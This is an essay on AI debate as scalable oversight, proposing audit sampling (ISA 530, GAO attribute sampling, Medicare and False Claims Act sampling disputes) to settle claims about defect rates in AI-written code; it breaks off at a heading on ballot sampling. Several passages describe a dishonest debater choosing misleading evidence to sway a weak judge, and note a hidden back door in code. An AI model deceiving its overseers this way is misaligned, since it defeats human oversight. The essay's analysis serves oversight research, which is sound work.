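# Audit sampling as a way to settle disputes over defect rates in AI debate

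## What kind of claim is in dispute, and why can the judge not check it directly?

In AI safety research, debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides which side wins. The judge is a person, or a smaller AI model that stands in for one. Debate is part of research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose output is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. The dispute before the judge could concern a single point, such as whether a proof contains an error, or a proportion, such as the share of functions in a codebase that are defective. Auditors of company accounts routinely face claims about proportions. They often check them by audit sampling, which means examining a random sample of records closely and using it to draw conclusions about the whole set. A debate could in principle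 use the same procedure, provided that the judge can trust that the sample was drawn at random and can tell a good item from a bad one.

### The debate proposal

AI debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which starts from a problem in training AI systems. For an easy task, a person can show the system what to do. For a harder one, the person can't do the task but can still recognise a good result. For tasks that are harder still, the result may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the person can settle.

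Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The debate is zero-sum, so each debater does best by exposing flaws in the opponent's case. The system is trained on the verdicts, and afterwards it can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of each place. The debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can decide, and the outcome counts as evidence about the lines nobody pursued, because each debater had an incentive to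 choose the strongest reply available.

All of this depends on the three researchers' central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that the two systems must be equally able and one of them must be truthful, which they doubt is realistic. Arguments whose flaw is very hard to find are another difficulty. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe the experimental record as mixed.

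The 2018 proposal also covers answers that are too large for the judge to read, such as a hundred-page report. The debaters may then reveal small parts of the answer as they argue, provided nobody can falsify those parts. Any debate about a large piece of work relies on this rule.

### Claims that one defect settles, and claims that it does not

Suppose an AI system has written a codebase of 12,000 functions, which are named pieces of a program that each do one job. Alice defends the code, claiming that at most 2% of the functions are defective, while Bob claims that at least 5% are. They agree that a function is defective if some permitted input makes it return a result that violates its specification.

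Four terms from auditing and complexity theory are useful for describing the dispute. The population is the complete set of parts that the claim is about, here the 12,000 functions. A unit is a single part that can be drawn and judged, here one function. The defect rate is the share of units in the population that are defective under the agreed definition. A witness is a specific defect that a debater can point to and the judge can check, such as a function, an input, and the wrong result the function produces for that input. A witness may be hard to find but is quick to check.

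In numbers, Alice says that at most 240 functions are defective, while Bob says that at least 600 are. If there were 400, both would be wrong. The same kind of dispute arises over a novel, where Alice might say that at most 2% of the scenes contradict an earlier scene, or over a plan, where she might say that at most 2% of the steps need something that no earlier step supplies.

One defective function would have been enough to refute Alice if she had claimed that no function is defective, or to prove Bob right if he had claimed only that some function is. Debate suits such claims very well because Bob does the searching, through all 12,000 functions if he must, and the judge looks only at the one he finds. The rules also favour Bob, since Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many others stand.

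"At most 2% are defective" is an aggregate claim, meaning a claim about how many of the parts have some property. A single witness shows only that at least one of the 12,000 functions is defective, a rate of at least 0.008%. Alice's claim already allows for up to 240 defects, so she can agree that Bob's example is a bug and still maintain her claim. If the debaters could prove their points only by showing the judge one function at a time, they would need the following numbers of functions.

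| Claim | To prove it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No function is defective | 12,000 sound functions | 1 defective function |
| Some function is defective | 1 defective function | 12,000 sound functions |
| At most 2% are defective | 11,760 sound functions | 241 defective functions |
| At least 5% are defective | 600 defective functions | 11,401 sound functions |

A debate has no room for 241 exhibits, let alone 11,760, so Bob can show only a selection, say twenty real defects, some of them embarrassing. A judge who has just looked at twenty bugs in a row will probably think badly of the codebase. Yet the codebase contains 24 defective functions at a defect rate of 0.2% and 2,400 at a rate of 20%, and a capable Bob can find twenty in either case. The judge would see much the same list both times, and its length depends on Bob's skill at searching and the time he has under the rules. Alice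 cannot fix this by showing sound functions, because even at a rate of 20% she has 9,600 to choose from.

Evidence chosen by interested parties can still help a judge. In their one experiment with AI debaters, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a handwritten image showed, in front of a judge that could not see the image. The debaters took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. They could not misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels. The judge, a small neural network, named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though its opponent could argue for whichever wrong digit was easiest to defend. Choosing the pixels helped because a few good ones can be enough to tell a 4 from a 7. A defect rate can't be established this way. Any twenty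 functions Bob picks could come from a codebase with a 2% defect rate or one with a 5% rate, so the judge needs to know how often defects turn up in functions picked at random.

### Why the judge cannot read everything

Checking all 12,000 functions at ten minutes each would take the judge 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, for one verdict, and training requires a great many verdicts. Chen and colleagues make the same point with the example of an AI system that learns to write long legal contracts. Whether a contract is correct depends on every passage in it, and having a person read the whole document carefully to produce a single training label would be unreasonably expensive.

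AI models already write a large volume of code outside training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they roughly measure how much a reviewer has to check. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents drafted that many pull requests (proposals to change a codebase) on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

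How closely people look at this code is harder to establish. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied pull requests in open-source AI projects. Another person had formally reviewed about 80% of merged changes with no detected AI use, much as in early 2024. The figure was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use. The number of review comments per thousand lines fell much further, and by June 2026 it was 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. Comments are only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing, but a fall of that size suggests that people are approving more code than they study.

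Some evidence points the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among repositories that accept pull requests from AI agents, the share that merged every such request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Maintainers seem to have become more careful, which takes them more effort. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the open-source query engine DataFusion, describes an account that opened twelve pull requests in under three hours, and observes that creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one.

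Even perfect review of this kind would not answer Alice and Bob's question. A reviewer reads a proposed change and decides whether to accept it, but nobody in that process counts how many of the 12,000 functions in the finished codebase are defective.

### Counting by repeated halving

Irving and colleagues foresaw that debaters would have to argue about quantities, and described a way to do it without reading everything. Their example is the number of primes below a very large number. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime.

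The procedure also works on the codebase, with a small change. Alice numbers the functions from 1 to 12,000 and divides her allowance of 240 defects between the two halves of the list, for example at most 150 in the first 6,000 and at most 90 in the rest. If the codebase contains more than 240 defective functions, at least one half exceeds its allowance. Bob names that half, Alice splits its allowance again, and after at most fourteen rounds they reach one function that Alice calls sound and Bob calls defective. The judge examines that function and declares the winner.

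This procedure takes the judge very little work, but it is hard for the debaters. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple average over a large data set forces a debate of this type through many rounds, that the judge has to understand which subset is under discussion at each stage, and that the debaters have to work out the statistics of every subset they reach. A numbered list solves the judge's problem, and fourteen rounds are manageable, so the serious difficulty is how much the debaters must know. To be safe whichever half Bob picks, Alice must distribute her 240 allowances so that they cover every defective function in the codebase. In effect, she needs a list of at most 240 suspect functions that includes every defective one, and a developer with such a list would simply repair them. If Alice has good grounds to believe that the rate is about 1% but cannot say where the defects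 are, she may lose the debate even though her claim is true.

The verdict also depends on one function. If the judge misreads it, or if it is borderline under the agreed definition, the wrong side wins. The procedure treats a codebase with 241 defects the same as one with 2,400, since Alice's claim is false in both. It is far more precise than this dispute requires. Alice's and Bob's claims differ by at least 360 defective functions, so a judge could choose between them from a reasonably good estimate.

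## How do auditors test a claim about records they cannot all examine?

Financial auditors routinely estimate error rates from samples. For example, a government agency might pay 40,000 invoices in a year and claim that an authorised manager approved each one before payment. Checking every file would take too long, so the auditors draw a random sample, count the payments that lack a valid approval, and use that count to estimate the rate across all the invoices. This is called attribute sampling, in which each item either passes or fails, regardless of its size. Alice and Bob need a similar test, since each function in their codebase is either defective or sound.

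The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules in International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530), and national bodies publish their own editions. The External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011) is the New Zealand edition and conforms to the international text. The standard consists mostly of principles. Auditors of US federal agencies can find specific numbers in the *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, updated in June.

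ISA 530 is not under revision. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), updated in October, lists no project on sampling, though it includes new drafts of the standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk, both open for comment until December 15. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules work on the materiality standard, ISA 320, from 2027. That could affect sampling indirectly, because auditors use materiality to decide how large an error in the accounts they can tolerate. The British edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), has the same requirements as the New Zealand edition.

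### From the purpose of the test to the result

The auditors start by defining the purpose of the test. With the invoices, they want to know whether the approval procedure works well enough to rely on. If it does, they can do less checking of the amounts.

Next they define a deviation, the auditing term for an item that fails such a test. GAO's example for payments is "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual". The definition has to cover every failure that matters for the purpose, and nothing else. In the External Reporting Board's example, a payment posted to the wrong customer's account may not count as an error in a test of the total that customers owe, since the total stays the same. It could still matter to an auditor looking for fraud. Alice and Bob would need to settle such cases before anyone sees the sample. Otherwise, once they knew which functions were in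 the sample, Bob could stretch the definition and Alice could narrow it.

The auditors then identify the population and check that their list of it is complete, because a random sample from a partial list can't support conclusions about the items left out. GAO also tells auditors to record the source of the list and the period it covers, and to treat offices as separate populations if they run their controls too differently. For the codebase, someone would have to list all 12,000 functions, and Bob should be able to check that Alice has not left out the worst ones.

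The size of the sample depends mainly on three numbers:

- The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate at which the auditors would still rely on the procedure. GAO plans its samples around 5%.
- The expected rate is the auditors' forecast of the actual rate. They base it on what they know of the organisation or on a small preliminary sample. If it is unacceptably high, they normally skip the test, since they already have reason not to rely on the procedure.
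- The accepted risk is the chance they are willing to take of relying on a procedure that fails more often than they can tolerate. For tests of controls, GAO's auditors generally accept 10%, or in their terms work at 90% confidence, because interviews, observation and other tests give them further evidence on the same point.

Auditors need a larger sample when the tolerable rate is lower, the expected rate is higher, or they accept less risk. The size of the population hardly matters once it is large. GAO uses the same sample sizes for every population above 5,000 items, so Alice and Bob would need the same sample size for a million functions as for 12,000.

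Auditors select the items with a random number generator, or take items at a fixed interval, such as every fiftieth, from a random starting point. A fixed interval can bias the sample if the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval. ISA 530 also describes haphazard selection, where the auditor picks items without any system while trying to avoid bias, but rules it out for statistical sampling. A block of neighbouring items is rarely suitable either, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. For example, the same programmer may have written twenty functions in one file at around the same time.

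After testing every item in the sample, the auditors compare the number of deviations with the number their plan allows. For 78 items, GAO allows one. A sample with two deviations fails, even though its deviation rate of 2.6% is below the tolerable rate of 5%. The auditors have to compare the tolerable rate with an upper limit, which is the highest population rate still reasonably consistent with the sample. For two deviations in 78 items, the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 6.7%.

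A failed sample can still support a weaker conclusion. Suppose the auditors provisionally rated the risk of relying on the approval procedure as low, and their plan allowed no deviations in a sample of 45 items. If they find one, GAO lets them rate the risk as moderate, because one in 45 is acceptable at a tolerable rate of 10%. If they find two, they must conclude that the procedure isn't working. A judge could grade a verdict on Alice's claim in the same way.

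Auditors may not add items to a failed sample and look up the new total in the same table. GAO considers it generally inappropriate to expand a sample unless the auditors planned for this in advance. The External Reporting Board is more permissive and mentions a larger sample as one possible response to an inconclusive result. GAO's caution is statistically sound, because a second attempt gives a bad population another chance to pass, which raises the risk above the 10% that the auditors accepted. In a dispute, the losing side would want to add more items.

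### Accepting a bad population and rejecting a good one

Auditors can draw the wrong conclusion from a random sample even if they judge every item in it correctly. ISA 530 calls this sampling risk and distinguishes two errors. The auditors may decide that a procedure works when it actually fails too often, or that it fails too often when it actually works.

Auditors worry mainly about accepting a bad population, because they may then approve accounts that are wrong, and nothing in the audit would prompt anyone to look again. Rejecting a good population wastes time and money, but it usually leads to extra work that tends to reveal the mistake, so the final opinion is still likely to be right.

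GAO's sample sizes reflect this priority. The first two columns below show its plan for a tolerable rate of 5% at 90% confidence. The other two show how often each sample would lead to a wrong conclusion, calculated with the binomial formula for independent draws.

| Items examined | Deviations allowed | Chance of accepting a population with a 5% deviation rate | Chance of rejecting a population with a 2% deviation rate |
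|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 78 | 1 | 9% | 46% |
| 105 | 2 | 10% | 35% |
| 132 | 3 | 10% | 27% |
| 158 | 4 | 10% | 21% |

All five samples give almost the same protection against accepting a bad population, but they differ greatly in how often they lead auditors to reject a good one. If exactly 2% of the functions in Alice's codebase were defective, her claim would be true, but auditors using a sample of 45 would reject it three times out of five. GAO recommends the 45-item sample only for auditors who expect no deviations, and suggests a larger one if they expect some.

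The auditors' reason for tolerating the second error is weaker in a debate. An auditor who wrongly rejects a good population does more work and usually discovers the mistake. But a debate may end with the verdict, and if developers train the debaters on verdicts, Alice would then be trained on a loss she did not deserve. A debate over a defect rate therefore probably needs explicit limits on both errors.

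### Statistical and judgment-based sampling

Under ISA 530, a sample is statistical only if auditors select the items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the results, including the sampling risk. Any other sample is non-statistical. Auditors may use either kind, and may use professional judgment to choose the size and items of a non-statistical sample, but they must still aim for a representative sample. According to the External Reporting Board's text, size does not distinguish the two kinds, so 500 hand-picked items are still a non-statistical sample.

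GAO also recognises what it calls nonstatistical selection, in which auditors choose items to draw conclusions about those items alone. For example, they might examine the ten largest contracts because those contracts matter in themselves. Bob's list of twenty bugs is this kind of evidence.

Judgment-based sampling can work well in an ordinary audit, where an independent professional picks the items. Alice and Bob have no such person, so each would suspect any selection the other made, and neither could calculate the chance that it was misleading. With a random sample they can calculate that chance, provided they both accept that the draw was random.

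### Items that cause arguments

The planned test will not apply to some items in a sample. For example, auditors checking whether payments were authorised may draw a cheque that the organisation cancelled, which needed no authorisation. If they are satisfied that the cheque was properly cancelled, they examine a replacement.

If an organisation has lost the documents for a payment, and the auditors can find no suitable alternative evidence, they must count the payment as a deviation. Otherwise, an organisation could improve its results by losing its worst files. GAO adds that the auditors need not pursue a missing item if the sample would pass even with that item counted as a deviation, though they must still consider whether its absence points to fraud. In the codebase, the judge would count a function as defective if it can't be tested because its specification is missing. This gives Alice,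 who is defending the code, a reason to keep it in a form that others can check.

Alice might also admit that a function in the sample is defective but call it a one-off, caused perhaps by a mistake during a file transfer. ISA 530 lets auditors set a deviation aside as an anomaly, but only in "extremely rare circumstances" and with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the population. They have to do additional work to establish that the problem affects nothing else. A plausible explanation is not enough, since one can be found for almost any single defect. If an error in an amount qualifies as an anomaly, auditors leave it out when they project the sample's errors onto the rest of the population, but they still have to consider the error itself.

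Auditors must also investigate the nature and cause of every deviation, not just count them. If several deviations share a feature, such as a location, a product line or a period of time, the auditors may decide to find every item in the population with that feature and extend their tests to those items. Deviations can also be intentional, which may indicate fraud. Four missing initials in a sample of 158 would pass GAO's test, but if one of the four turned out to be a forged approval, the auditors would have a serious problem that the rate does not reveal. Similarly, a codebase's defect rate would not reveal that one of the defects was a deliberate back door.

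Auditors often divide a population into strata, groups of similar items that they sample separately. This can let them concentrate on risky items, or use a smaller total sample when the items in each group are alike. Results from one stratum apply only to that stratum. In the External Reporting Board's example, 20% of the items in an account make up 90% of its value. An auditor who samples only those items can draw a conclusion about that 90%, but needs other evidence for the remaining 10%, unless it is too small to matter. If Bob persuaded the judge to sample only the payment-handling code because it is the most complicated, a high defect rate there would not establish the rate across all 12,000 functions.

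### Giving larger items a greater chance

In an attribute sample, an invoice for $10 has the same chance of selection as one for $1 million. This works well for estimating how often a procedure fails, but it is inefficient for estimating how much money is misstated. To estimate amounts, auditors often use monetary unit sampling, a form of value-weighted selection in which they select individual dollars and then examine the invoices that contain them.

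Suppose five invoices add up to $100,000, and the auditors want to select four dollars. They divide the total by four to get an interval of $25,000, choose a random starting point within the first interval, and count forward in steps of $25,000. If they start at dollar 17,000, they select dollars 17,000, 42,000, 67,000 and 92,000.

| Invoice | Amount | Position in the running total | Chance of selection | Dollars selected |
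|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 1 to 50,000 | 100% | 17,000 and 42,000 |
| B | $25,000 | 50,001 to 75,000 | 100% | 67,000 |
| C | $15,000 | 75,001 to 90,000 | 60% | none |
| D | $8,000 | 90,001 to 98,000 | 32% | 92,000 |
| E | $2,000 | 98,001 to 100,000 | 8% | none |

The auditors examine invoices A, B and D, which contain 83% of the money. Any invoice at least as large as the interval is certain to be selected. Suppose A and B are correct but D should have been $6,000, so the books overstate it by a quarter. The selected dollar in D represents an interval of $25,000, so the auditors estimate the total overstatement as a quarter of that, or $6,250. They would then add an allowance for sampling risk, which would be very large with only four selections.

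The method is good at finding amounts that are too high but poor at finding amounts that are too low. In this example, a $50,000 debt recorded as $500 would have only a 2% chance of being selected, and an unrecorded debt would have no chance.

Auditors can combine tests of amounts with tests of controls. In GAO's example, the test of amounts needs a value-weighted sample of 135 items, and the test of controls needs 45 items. The auditors may check the controls on all 135 items or draw a separate sample of 45. GAO advises them to consult a sampling specialist before drawing conclusions about controls from a value-weighted sample, in which large items appear more often than they do in the population.

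The codebase has no dollar amounts, but Alice and Bob could weight each function by its length or by how often the program calls it. Weighting would change the claim they are arguing about. If the few defective functions are among those called most often, "at most 2% of functions are defective" can be true while "at most 2% of calls go to a defective function" is false. Alice and Bob would therefore have to choose the weighting along with the claim, before drawing the sample.

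### Sample sizes in real compliance rules

Some regulators fix the sample size so that auditors don't have to work it out each time. US gasoline rules do this for auditors who check manufacturers' records of fuel batches and deliveries. The government removed the older version of the rule, section 80.127 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, on January 1, 2022, according to J. J. Keller (2021), a publisher of compliance guides. Section 1090.1805 keeps the same numbers, as shown in *Attestation Engagements* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, as of June 16, 2026.

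Under the current rule, auditors examine 29 items from any population of 66 or more. For smaller populations they examine 25, 20 or 19 items, or the whole population if it has fewer than 19. They may instead calculate a sample size for 95% confidence, a tolerable rate of 10% and an expected rate of zero. In either case they must draw a simple random sample. Auditors who use another method to set the sample size must justify it in their report, and the method must be at least as strong and as free from bias.

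*Attribute Sampling* (2011), by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), has a similar table for audits of housing programmes. The table below compares its numbers for populations over 200 with the fuel rule and GAO's sample sizes. All of them apply when auditors expect no deviations.

| Rule | Confidence | Tolerable rate | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, tests of controls | 90% | 5% | 45 |
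| GAO, compliance tests where controls are effective | 80% | 5% | 32 |
| GAO, compliance tests where controls are not effective | 95% | 5% | 58 |
| eCFR, fuel records | 95% | 10% | 29 |
| HUD OIG, less important requirements | 90% | 5% or 10% | 50 or 25 |
| HUD OIG, more important requirements | 95% | 5% or 10% | 65 or 35 |

For the same confidence and tolerable rate, the numbers are close, but HUD's are somewhat higher, partly because the inspector general's office rounded up the results of its sampling software, for example from 48 to 50.

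HUD's minimum sample sizes for small populations are much lower. For a population of 50 to 99 items, the guide suggests examining at least ten. If ten items out of 99 were bad, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about a third of the time. The fuel rule would require a sample of 29, which would miss them all only about 2.5% of the time. The guide warns that its numbers are minimums and do not replace professional judgment.

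The fuel rule and HUD OIG both require auditors to report every exception they find. HUD OIG also requires them to investigate the causes, though they need not enlarge the sample. The tolerable rate determines only what auditors can conclude from a sample with no exceptions. By the fuel rule's standard, a judge who examined 29 random functions and found no defects could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1,200 of the 12,000 functions are defective. That would not be enough to establish Alice's claim that at most 240 are.

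## How do opposing parties fight over samples in courts and elections?

In an ordinary audit, the auditors choose the sample, assess each item and report the result, and nobody argues the other side before a judge. Two US practices are more like Alice and Bob's dispute. When the government uses a sample to reclaim money from health-care providers, the providers can contest the sample before judges. After an election, officials can check a machine count against randomly drawn paper ballots, and they design the check to convince a losing candidate who is looking for reasons to doubt the result.

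### Projecting errors from a sample of medical claims

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Medicare often pays a provider's claim first and asks for the medical records later, if at all. If a provider seems to have overbilled, a CMS contractor can draw a random sample of the provider's paid claims from a given period and check them against the records. The contractor then projects the errors to all the provider's claims from that period. The rules are in chapter 8 of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual.

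Since 2003, the law has allowed projection only after a finding of a "sustained or high level of payment error" or after a failed attempt to educate the provider. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) gave an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review as one example of a high level. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (January 2023) replaced that figure with a comparison to similar providers. A contractor could also rely on a provider's past record or on allegations by its employees. The provider can't appeal this finding, and the law firm Hall Render reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that it had no authority to review one.

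The contractor makes a sampling frame, which is a list of every unit it could draw. A unit may be a single claim or a group of claims, such as all the claims for one patient. A statistician has to approve the method.

The contractor normally demands the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, which is less than its best estimate of the overpayment. CMS kept this rule in a further update in April 2023. About nine in ten audits should produce a lower limit below the true overpayment, although CMS concedes that the standard formulas can't guarantee exactly 90%. GAO's auditors use an upper limit, but CMS is taking money from providers, so it resolves the uncertainty in their favor.

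Suppose a provider received $100 for each of 10,000 claims, or $1 million in all. The contractor samples 100 claims and rejects 30 completely. The table shows what happens if the provider appeals, with the lower limit calculated using the usual normal approximation.

| Result | Sampled claims rejected | Best estimate of overpayment | Amount demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 30 | $300,000 | about $241,000 |
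| Provider wins 6 claims on appeal | 24 | $240,000 | about $185,000 |
| Provider wins 15 claims on appeal | 15 | $150,000 | about $104,000 |
| Provider wins 6 claims and the judge rejects the sampling method | 24 | none | $2,400 |

The six claims in the second row are worth $600, but winning them reduces the demand by about $56,000. Each sampled claim represents a hundred others, so both sides have reason to fight over it much harder than its own value would justify.

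CMS sets no minimum sample size. A smaller sample gives a wider interval and therefore a lower demand. If the contractor had sampled only 30 claims and rejected the same 30%, or nine claims, it could have demanded only about $190,000. The government therefore bears most of the loss from imprecision, which weakens a provider's complaint that the sample was too small.

### How providers attack the projection

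Relias Media's *Scrutinize sampling to challenge overpayment demands*, an older article based on interviews with health-care lawyers, lists sample size, randomness, stratification and relative error as the main targets for a challenge. Providers can also dispute the sampling frame and the findings on individual claims.

A challenge to the frame disputes which claims the contractor could have drawn. CMS tells contractors to leave out units for which Medicare paid nothing, so a claim that Medicare wrongly refused to pay can't enter the sample and offset an overpayment. A partial underpayment on a sampled claim does count in the provider's favour. Contractors must keep enough documentation for someone else to rebuild the frame.

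They must also record the source of their random numbers and the seed, the starting number from which a computer program generates the rest. With the seed, the program and the frame, the provider's statistician can repeat the draw and should get the same claims. But this check would not reveal that a contractor had tried five seeds and kept the one that gave the worst-looking claims, because the recorded seed would still reproduce the sample.

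Maxmed, a home health agency in Texas, went to court to challenge the randomness of the sample used to audit its claims. A contractor had reviewed 40 claims, denied 39 and projected an overpayment of $773,967 (Western District of Texas, *Maxmed Healthcare, Inc. v. Burwell*, 2016). According to Werfel's *Court Decision Overpayment Determination Statistical Sampling* (2017), an administrative law judge threw out the projection, the Medicare Appeals Council restored it, and the district court sided with the council. Maxmed appealed again, arguing that the contractor had failed to document the random numbers and that the sampled claims were not independent, since all 40 came from only 22 patients.

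CMS's manual has an answer to the second argument. Two claims for the same patient may well contain the same mistake, but independence in sampling concerns how the claims are drawn. Whether a claim was overpaid is already fixed, though unknown, and selecting another claim doesn't change it. This is correct for a simple random sample of claims. If a contractor draws whole patients, it has to use a formula for samples of patients, because 40 claims from 22 patients may then carry much less information than 40 claims drawn separately.

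Maxmed also argued that nobody can determine medical necessity without examining each patient's claims. The National Law Review reports that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected this argument too, because Congress and CMS had envisioned sampling in such cases.

A provider can gain far more by getting the sampling method thrown out than by winning on individual claims. In one case published by HHS, CMS's parent department, claims for 38 home health patients were still in dispute when the provider reached an administrative law judge. The judge found that Medicare covered some or all of the claims for six of them, but also ruled the sampling method invalid and limited recovery to the sampled claims that remained unpayable. The Medicare Appeals Council then took up the case. If such a ruling stands, the contractor may be able to correct the method, or it may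 start again with a new sample.

CMS has tried to make such victories harder. Under its 2019 guidance, a provider must show an actual error that affects the amount demanded. A contractor's failure to follow the manual does not necessarily invalidate the projection. RACmonitor's *New Medicare Program Integrity Manual Favors Auditors, Not Providers* criticizes the guidance. CMS's position is reasonable because a missing form may not affect an estimate. But if the missing document is the record of how the contractor drew the sample, the provider may be unable to prove that the draw was biased.

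### Who has to prove what

In *Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1991), the D.C. Circuit considered whether the whole procedure was fair. Three home health agencies had been paid for thousands of claims. The government sampled 200 of more than 1,000 claims from Chaves County and demanded about $47,000. It sampled 320 of more than 10,000 from an agency in Bayonne and demanded over $1.5 million. The agencies reduced these sums by winning appeals on many of the sampled claims, but they wanted the court to forbid projecting from samples altogether. They argued that the law entitled them to appeal every denial, and that they could not appeal denials of claims that nobody had identified.

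The court ruled for the government. In its view, a projection estimates the total overcharge and does not determine that any particular claim outside the sample was bad. The agencies could challenge the estimate by disputing the findings on sampled claims or the statistics. They could also draw their own random sample and show that it had a lower denial rate, or prove that enough of their claims were valid to make the government's total impossible. The court admitted that the last option would be a "daunting burden" for a provider with thousands of claims. But it thought checking every claim would be just as daunting for the government, and saw nothing unlawful in placing the burden on the provider.

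The ruling is only a limited defence of sampling. The agencies complained that the samples were small but had never challenged their statistical validity in the earlier proceedings, so the court did not have to decide whether the projections were accurate. It also called the statutory question close and deferred to the government's reading under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The court relied partly on the idea that minor errors balance out. Random errors tend to, but a reviewer who is consistently too strict will produce an estimate that is too high, however many claims the contractor samples.

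### Can a sample prove fraud?

Recovering an overpayment does not require proof of fraud. Under the False Claims Act, the government can sue anyone who knowingly submits false claims and recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf. According to Reilly (2017), most courts have accepted samples as evidence of the amount of damages in these cases, but courts have split on whether a sample can establish liability.

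In *US v. Life Care Centers of America* (2014), a federal judge in Tennessee refused a nursing-home company's request to rule out sampling. The government had a random sample of 400 claims from 154,621, according to the ABA White Collar Crime Committee Newsletter. The judge thought reviewing every claim was impracticable and that a jury could decide how much weight the sample deserved. The company settled for $145 million in 2016, before any jury weighed the sample.

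*False Claims Act*, a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, criticises the judge for relying on decisions about damages. The difference between damages and liability matters because the Act attaches liability to each claim separately. If 30% of sampled claims are false, a court can estimate the government's loss without knowing which of the other claims are false. It is harder to see how the same figure proves that the company knowingly submitted any particular false claim.

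Other judges have refused sampling evidence. A federal court in Dallas rejected a whistleblower's sample in a hospice case (Arnall Golden Gregory, *Another Court Rejects Statistical Sampling*, 2016). In a South Carolina case against the nursing-home operator Agape, the trial judge required proof of every claim, of which there were between 53,000 and 61,000, according to the National Law Review. Vega (2018) notes that this was the first case in which a federal appeals court considered whether to allow such evidence, but the court did not decide. According to Morgan Lewis' *Proof by Proxy in FCA Suits*, the judges thought the answer depended too heavily on the facts of the case to be decided on appeal before the trial had finished.

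The Agape ruling seems to have greatly reduced the case's value. The parties settled for $275,000, although the government had earlier rejected a $2.5 million settlement, according to National Law Review's *FCA Relators Relying on Statistical Sampling Receive More Bad News*. When proving every claim individually would cost more than the sum in dispute, excluding the sample nearly decides the case. The government similarly argued for samples wherever a jury couldn't feasibly hear evidence on every claim in its *U.S. ex rel. Conroy v. Select Medical Corporation Statement of Interest* (2018).

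Commentators disagree about whether courts tend to accept sampling. The National Law Review wrote in 2017 that most district courts that had recently considered the issue were open to it. Kennedy (2019), in *Lies and Statistics*, wrote that courts had so far rejected statistical proof that could make these suits much cheaper. They may disagree partly because they count different things as acceptance, since a judge can let a jury see a sample without deciding that it is enough proof.

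In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to use a sample to calculate back pay for about 1.5 million women who accused the company of discrimination in pay and promotion. A lower court had approved the plan, which was to examine a sample of the women's cases, find the share that were valid, and use the average award to calculate back pay for everyone. The Supreme Court called this "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to defend its decisions about each employee individually.

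In Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no records of that time, so an expert estimated it from 744 video observations, and the Supreme Court allowed the workers to use the resulting averages. Manatt's *Using Statistical Sampling in False Claims Act Cases* emphasises that the court refused to ban statistical evidence outright and made its use depend on its reliability and the facts of each case.

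The court's test was whether a worker suing alone could have used the same evidence. A Tyson worker could have, because people doing similar jobs in the same plant needed similar amounts of time. A Wal-Mart employee could not have proved that her own manager discriminated against her by showing how managers treated women in other stores. Alice and Bob avoid this problem as long as they argue only about the rate, but it would arise if the judge used the rate to decide whether a particular function outside the sample was defective.

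### Drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough

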